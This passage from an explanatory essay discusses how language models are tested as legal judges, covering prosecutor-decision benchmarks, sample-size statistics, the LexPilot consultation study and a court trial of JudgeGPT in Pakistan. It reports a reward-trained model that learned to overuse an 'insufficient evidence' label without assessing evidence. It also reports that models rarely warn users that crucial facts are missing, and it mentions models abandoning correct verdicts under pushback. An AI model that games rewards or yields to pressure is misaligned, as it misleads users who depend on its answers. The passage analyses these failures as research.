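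Researchers can instead ask what a particular judge would decide, so that the correct answer for a dissenter differs from the one for the majority. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, models that received a profile of one justice's outlook gave that justice's answer 61.7% of the time, against 50% without a profile. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 71.2%. The profiles raised accuracy on dissents by 31 points and lowered it on the Court's opinions by 8. The paper argues that a meaningless profile might also have pulled models away from the majority's answer, but would have left overall accuracy at 50%, which is a good reason to think the profiles carried real information about the justices. A gain of about 10 points remained after the item closest to political ideology was removed, so other parts of the profile also mattered.

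Even the best model was wrong about the individual justice in nearly three cases out of ten. The paper also cites systems that learn each judge's habits from past records, including one that adapts language models to judges who write in Hebrew. A model could predict a judge's decisions well without being a good judge, since it would have to copy the judge's errors too.

### The missing cases

Most disputes never produce a judgment that a researcher can use. Parties settle, prosecutors drop charges, courts don't publish, and losers don't appeal. The missing cases differ systematically from the ones that remain. A landlord who is sure to lose will often return the deposit before the hearing, so the cases that reach a judge may be closer than the ones that settle. A model could then do better on ordinary disputes than its benchmark score suggests. Benchmarks that use top-court cases are filtered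 further, because someone must think a case worth fighting two or three times for it to get there.

In criminal law, the missing cases include most of those where the suspect should go free. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, point out that the acquittal rate in Chinese public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010. A program that always convicted would therefore match the courts in more than 99.9% of those cases. Most tests of legal judgment prediction avoid this problem by having the model identify which crime the defendant committed, so they don't measure whether it can recognize that there was no crime.

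To cover the earlier stage, Lu and colleagues collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors from 2014 to March 2026. A prosecutor can send the case to court or drop it because the evidence is insufficient, because the conduct is not a crime or the law excludes liability, or because the suspect is guilty but doesn't need punishment. The table compares the models' macro-F1 on charges in the older CAIL2018 cases with their macro-F1 on prosecutors' decisions. The last three columns give the F1 for each reason for dropping a case.

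| Model | Charge | Prosecutor's decision | Insufficient evidence | No crime or liability | Guilty, no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

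Every model did worse at choosing among four possible decisions than among about 200 possible charges. The size of the drop is uncertain because the CAIL2018 cases have been public for years and models may have seen them in training. The low scores for the last two reasons are more informative. A model that is good at naming crimes may still be poor at recognising self-defence or deciding when a guilty person deserves leniency.

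The mix of cases also affects these scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.54 for recognising dropped cases in the full collection, where they are a small minority, and 0.88 in a sample of 100 cases, of which prosecutors had dropped 75. The mix alone can cause a large gap. Suppose a model recognises 80% of dropped cases and wrongly labels 10% of the others as dropped. If prosecutors dropped 100 of 1,000 cases, the model correctly labels 80 of them but also labels 90 that went to court as dropped, so its F1 is 0.59. If prosecutors dropped 750, it correctly labels 600 of them and wrongly labels only 25 others as dropped, so its F1 is 0.87.

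Lu and colleagues kept the lopsided mix because they want the test to reflect real use. But they report that Chinese authorities publish decisions to drop a case far less often than decisions to prosecute, so the mix partly reflects which decisions are published. Two legal experts removed phrases that gave the decision away and added facts where the original account was too brief to support it. The added facts may have made the official answer easier to reach.

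Training a model on more of the missing cases doesn't necessarily fix the problem, because the model may learn to answer "insufficient evidence" more often without learning to assess the evidence. This happened when Lu and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small model, for correct decisions and raised the share of cases with insufficient evidence to 55% of its training set. The model then identified 91% of the test cases with insufficient evidence, up from 24%, but only 8% of the cases it gave this label had insufficient evidence, down from 64%.

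### Exam questions, clauses and summaries

Many researchers test smaller legal skills rather than full cases, which are long and hard to obtain. LegalBench, a widely used benchmark, has about 91,000 items from 36 sets of legal texts, according to the survey by Hu and colleagues. LexEval, a Chinese benchmark, covers six abilities, from remembering statutes to drafting documents and recognising ethical problems. Hu and colleagues argue that exam questions and prediction accuracy are not enough to assess models for real legal work.

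These substitutes have clear answer keys and can show where a model goes wrong. In the deposit dispute, one item might ask whether an email is a written complaint, and another whether a clause requires 30 days' notice. A model that fails such items is unlikely to apply the rule reliably, but it may pass them all and still be unable to decide whether the flat was unfit, or which of two witnesses to believe about the temperature. Much of a trial judge's work is settling the facts and selecting the details that matter, and a bar-exam question does both for the candidate. The multiple-choice format can also raise scores, since some models often choose the right option without seeing the question.

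Tests that require a written answer instead of a choice between options need another way of scoring. Hu and colleagues list ROUGE-L as a common method. It measures how much of the word sequence in an answer matches a reference text. "The landlord may keep the deposit" and "The landlord may not keep the deposit" differ by one word, so ROUGE-L would score them as nearly identical even though a different party wins in each.

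Some researchers use real cases but have another model shorten them. OpenAI's o1 summarized the 500 split decisions used to test whether models repeat their verdicts, and most of the appeals in Suttle and Lillis's study. Short summaries let researchers run thousands of trials and change the names, but a summary can omit the deciding fact.

The instruction to make both sides equally strong causes another problem when the court's outcome is the answer key. If the landlord lost because his argument was weak, a summary that strengthens it removes the reason he lost. A model could then judge the summary sensibly and still disagree with the court. These summaries are therefore better suited to measuring consistency, where every call uses the same text, than accuracy. A researcher could check how much the summaries change a model's decisions by having it judge a sample of cases from the summaries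 and again from the full records.

### What a small sample can show

Suppose a model matches the court in 21 of 30 cases, or 70%. If those cases are a random sample, the 95% interval, the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 52% to 83%. If one side wins 60% of such cases, the result doesn't show that the model beats a program that always picks that side.

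A rough formula for the margin on either side of the score is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of cases. For 21 out of 30 it gives 16 percentage points, and a more exact method shifts the range slightly downwards. The table uses that method to show how the interval shrinks for a model that scores 70%:

| Cases | 95% interval |
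|---|---|
| 30 | 52% to 83% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 300 | 65% to 75% |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% |

Small samples are even less useful for ranking models. Suppose a second model gets 24 of the same 30 cases right, including five that the first got wrong, but misses two that the first got right. Only those seven cases distinguish the models, and two equally good models would split seven cases at least that unevenly about 45% of the time.

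Asking more questions about the same cases adds less than the totals suggest. Lu and colleagues tested reasoning settings on 100 cases and ran each one eight times, which gives 800 answers per setting. As with the repeated calls on the 500 split decisions, those answers are not 800 independent tests. An estimate of how many they are worth is:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

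In this formula, *m* is the number of answers per case and *r* is how similar answers to the same case are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.8, the 800 answers give about as much information as 121 answers to separate cases. The margin of error for a score of 70% is then 8 points, compared with 3 points for 800 separate cases.

Other large totals have the same weakness. The 9,240 labels in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* come from 110 cases, and Suttle and Lillis drew about 24,000 decisions from 15 appeals. This much data can show precisely how models behave on those cases, but 15 appeals can't represent the work of three countries' courts. A larger sample of published judgments also wouldn't correct a biased selection, because it would still leave out cases that settled.

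### What laypeople leave out

Professional accounts of a case usually include the facts the dispute depends on, but a person asking a chatbot for help may not know which facts those are. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight law students and eight students without legal training read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. The students then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The two groups' messages were similar in length, but the law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. Real plaintiffs know their own cases better than these students did, though they also have more reason to leave out awkward facts.

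The benchmark uses 432 judgments, with two invented consultations for each. One contains the facts that matter to the dispute, and the other omits them. Models predicted whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. They predicted from the incomplete consultation, from the same consultation after asking up to three rounds of questions, and from the complete one. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, played the client. The scores measure agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" is penalized four times as heavily as confusing either with "partly supported".

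| Model | Incomplete account | After questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LawLLM-7B (specialised in law) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Asking questions closed about 40% of the gap for Claude Opus 5 and about a quarter of it for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether asking helped depended on the questions. In a controlled comparison, Claude's score rose to 0.56 when the questions brought out the missing facts. When they didn't, it fell to 0.39, lower than with no questions at all. In the deposit dispute, the answer to "How did you tell the landlord?" could change the verdict, unlike the answer to "How long had you lived there?"

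Models also tend not to warn users that crucial information is missing. In a separate test, three models without special instructions gave this warning in only 4% to 7% of consultations and predicted a verdict directly in 34% to 41%.

*LexPilot* probably exaggerates the loss for a typical user. Experts removed critical facts until no definite conclusion was possible, whereas the students without legal training still supplied about two thirds of the critical facts. But the simulated client normally cooperates, while a real one may misremember or refuse to answer. The complete accounts also draw on facts that the court later found, which no client could state with the same certainty. So the figures show clearly that missing facts matter, but not how often a real tenant would get the wrong advice.

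### Testing a judge who has an assistant

Courts that use language models today mostly use them to help judges, and a test of that help answers a different question. The largest is a trial in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and a course on how to use it.
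- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges received only the general course.

Ash and Mehmood registered the trial with work satisfaction, case disposal rates and the quality of written rulings as planned outcomes. The paper also reports appeals.

The court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first training group in March 2024. In a district with the median share, about 20%, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%.

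The effect is surprisingly large. If those judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 31% more cases, or 36 more a month for a judge with the average load of 115. Yet judges in the special course logged in to JudgeGPT only about one and a half times a week over the first 40 weeks, so part of the increase may have another source. This result also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the training, because the records end in December 2024, before the two smaller groups began their courses.

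A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of trained judges was associated with 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a fall of less than 1%. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive, and it isn't statistically significant after their strictest corrections. It still provides some reassurance that faster work didn't cause a large increase in appeals. But the measure counts all appeals filed, whether or not they succeeded, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.

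A GPT model compared the quality of rulings that the same judge had written before and after the training. The judges submitted these rulings themselves through the courses, because Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise lower-court judgments. The model rated the later ruling as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the special course, and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample. Their combined view matched the model's choice 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% of the time that they agreed with each other. That supports the measure, but GPT might favour prose that a related model helped to write, and the judges may have submitted their better work.

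These outcomes don't show whether JudgeGPT would have picked the right winner. In nearly 60% of their prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they asked for something closer to judging, such as an assessment of the right decision or a reasoned order with little input from the judge. Even then, the judge could reject the answer, so the court records would look the same whether the chatbot gave bad verdicts that judges corrected or good ones that they ignored. Mehmood and colleagues state that they do not study AI as a replacement for judges.

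The study of default judgments has the same limit, although it measures accuracy more directly. Its 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate, on average across requirements, when a language model suggested answers with quotations from the case file. On requirements that needed a long search through documents, errors fell by up to 62% and the time taken by up to 34%. The students could check each quotation, so the study measures the accuracy of a person and a model working together.

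### What a sound test would report

A test of a model's own verdicts needs enough detail for a reader to see what the score means and where it might apply. No published test seems to report all of the following:

- **Answer key:** which of the four keys the test uses, who set it, and how often experts agreed with it. For appeals, this includes the judges' vote, with separate scores for unanimous and split decisions.
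- **Case selection:** which courts and kinds of dispute the cases come from, what share of similar disputes never reached judgment, who wrote the facts, and whether a model shortened them.
- **Dates:** when the court ruled, when the model's training data end, and when the researchers ran the test, along with the exact model version and settings.
- **Baseline:** the score from always choosing the most common outcome and the score of a simple keyword search, next to the model's score and its 95% interval. The interval should count cases, not calls.
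- **Repeat calls:** how many times the model judged each identical text, and how often two of those verdicts differed.
- **Paired changes:** how often the verdict changed after an edit that shouldn't matter and after one that should, with lawyers confirming which is which.
- **Pushback:** how often the model gave up right verdicts and how often it corrected wrong ones, with separate figures for objections that contain a good legal reason and objections that don't.
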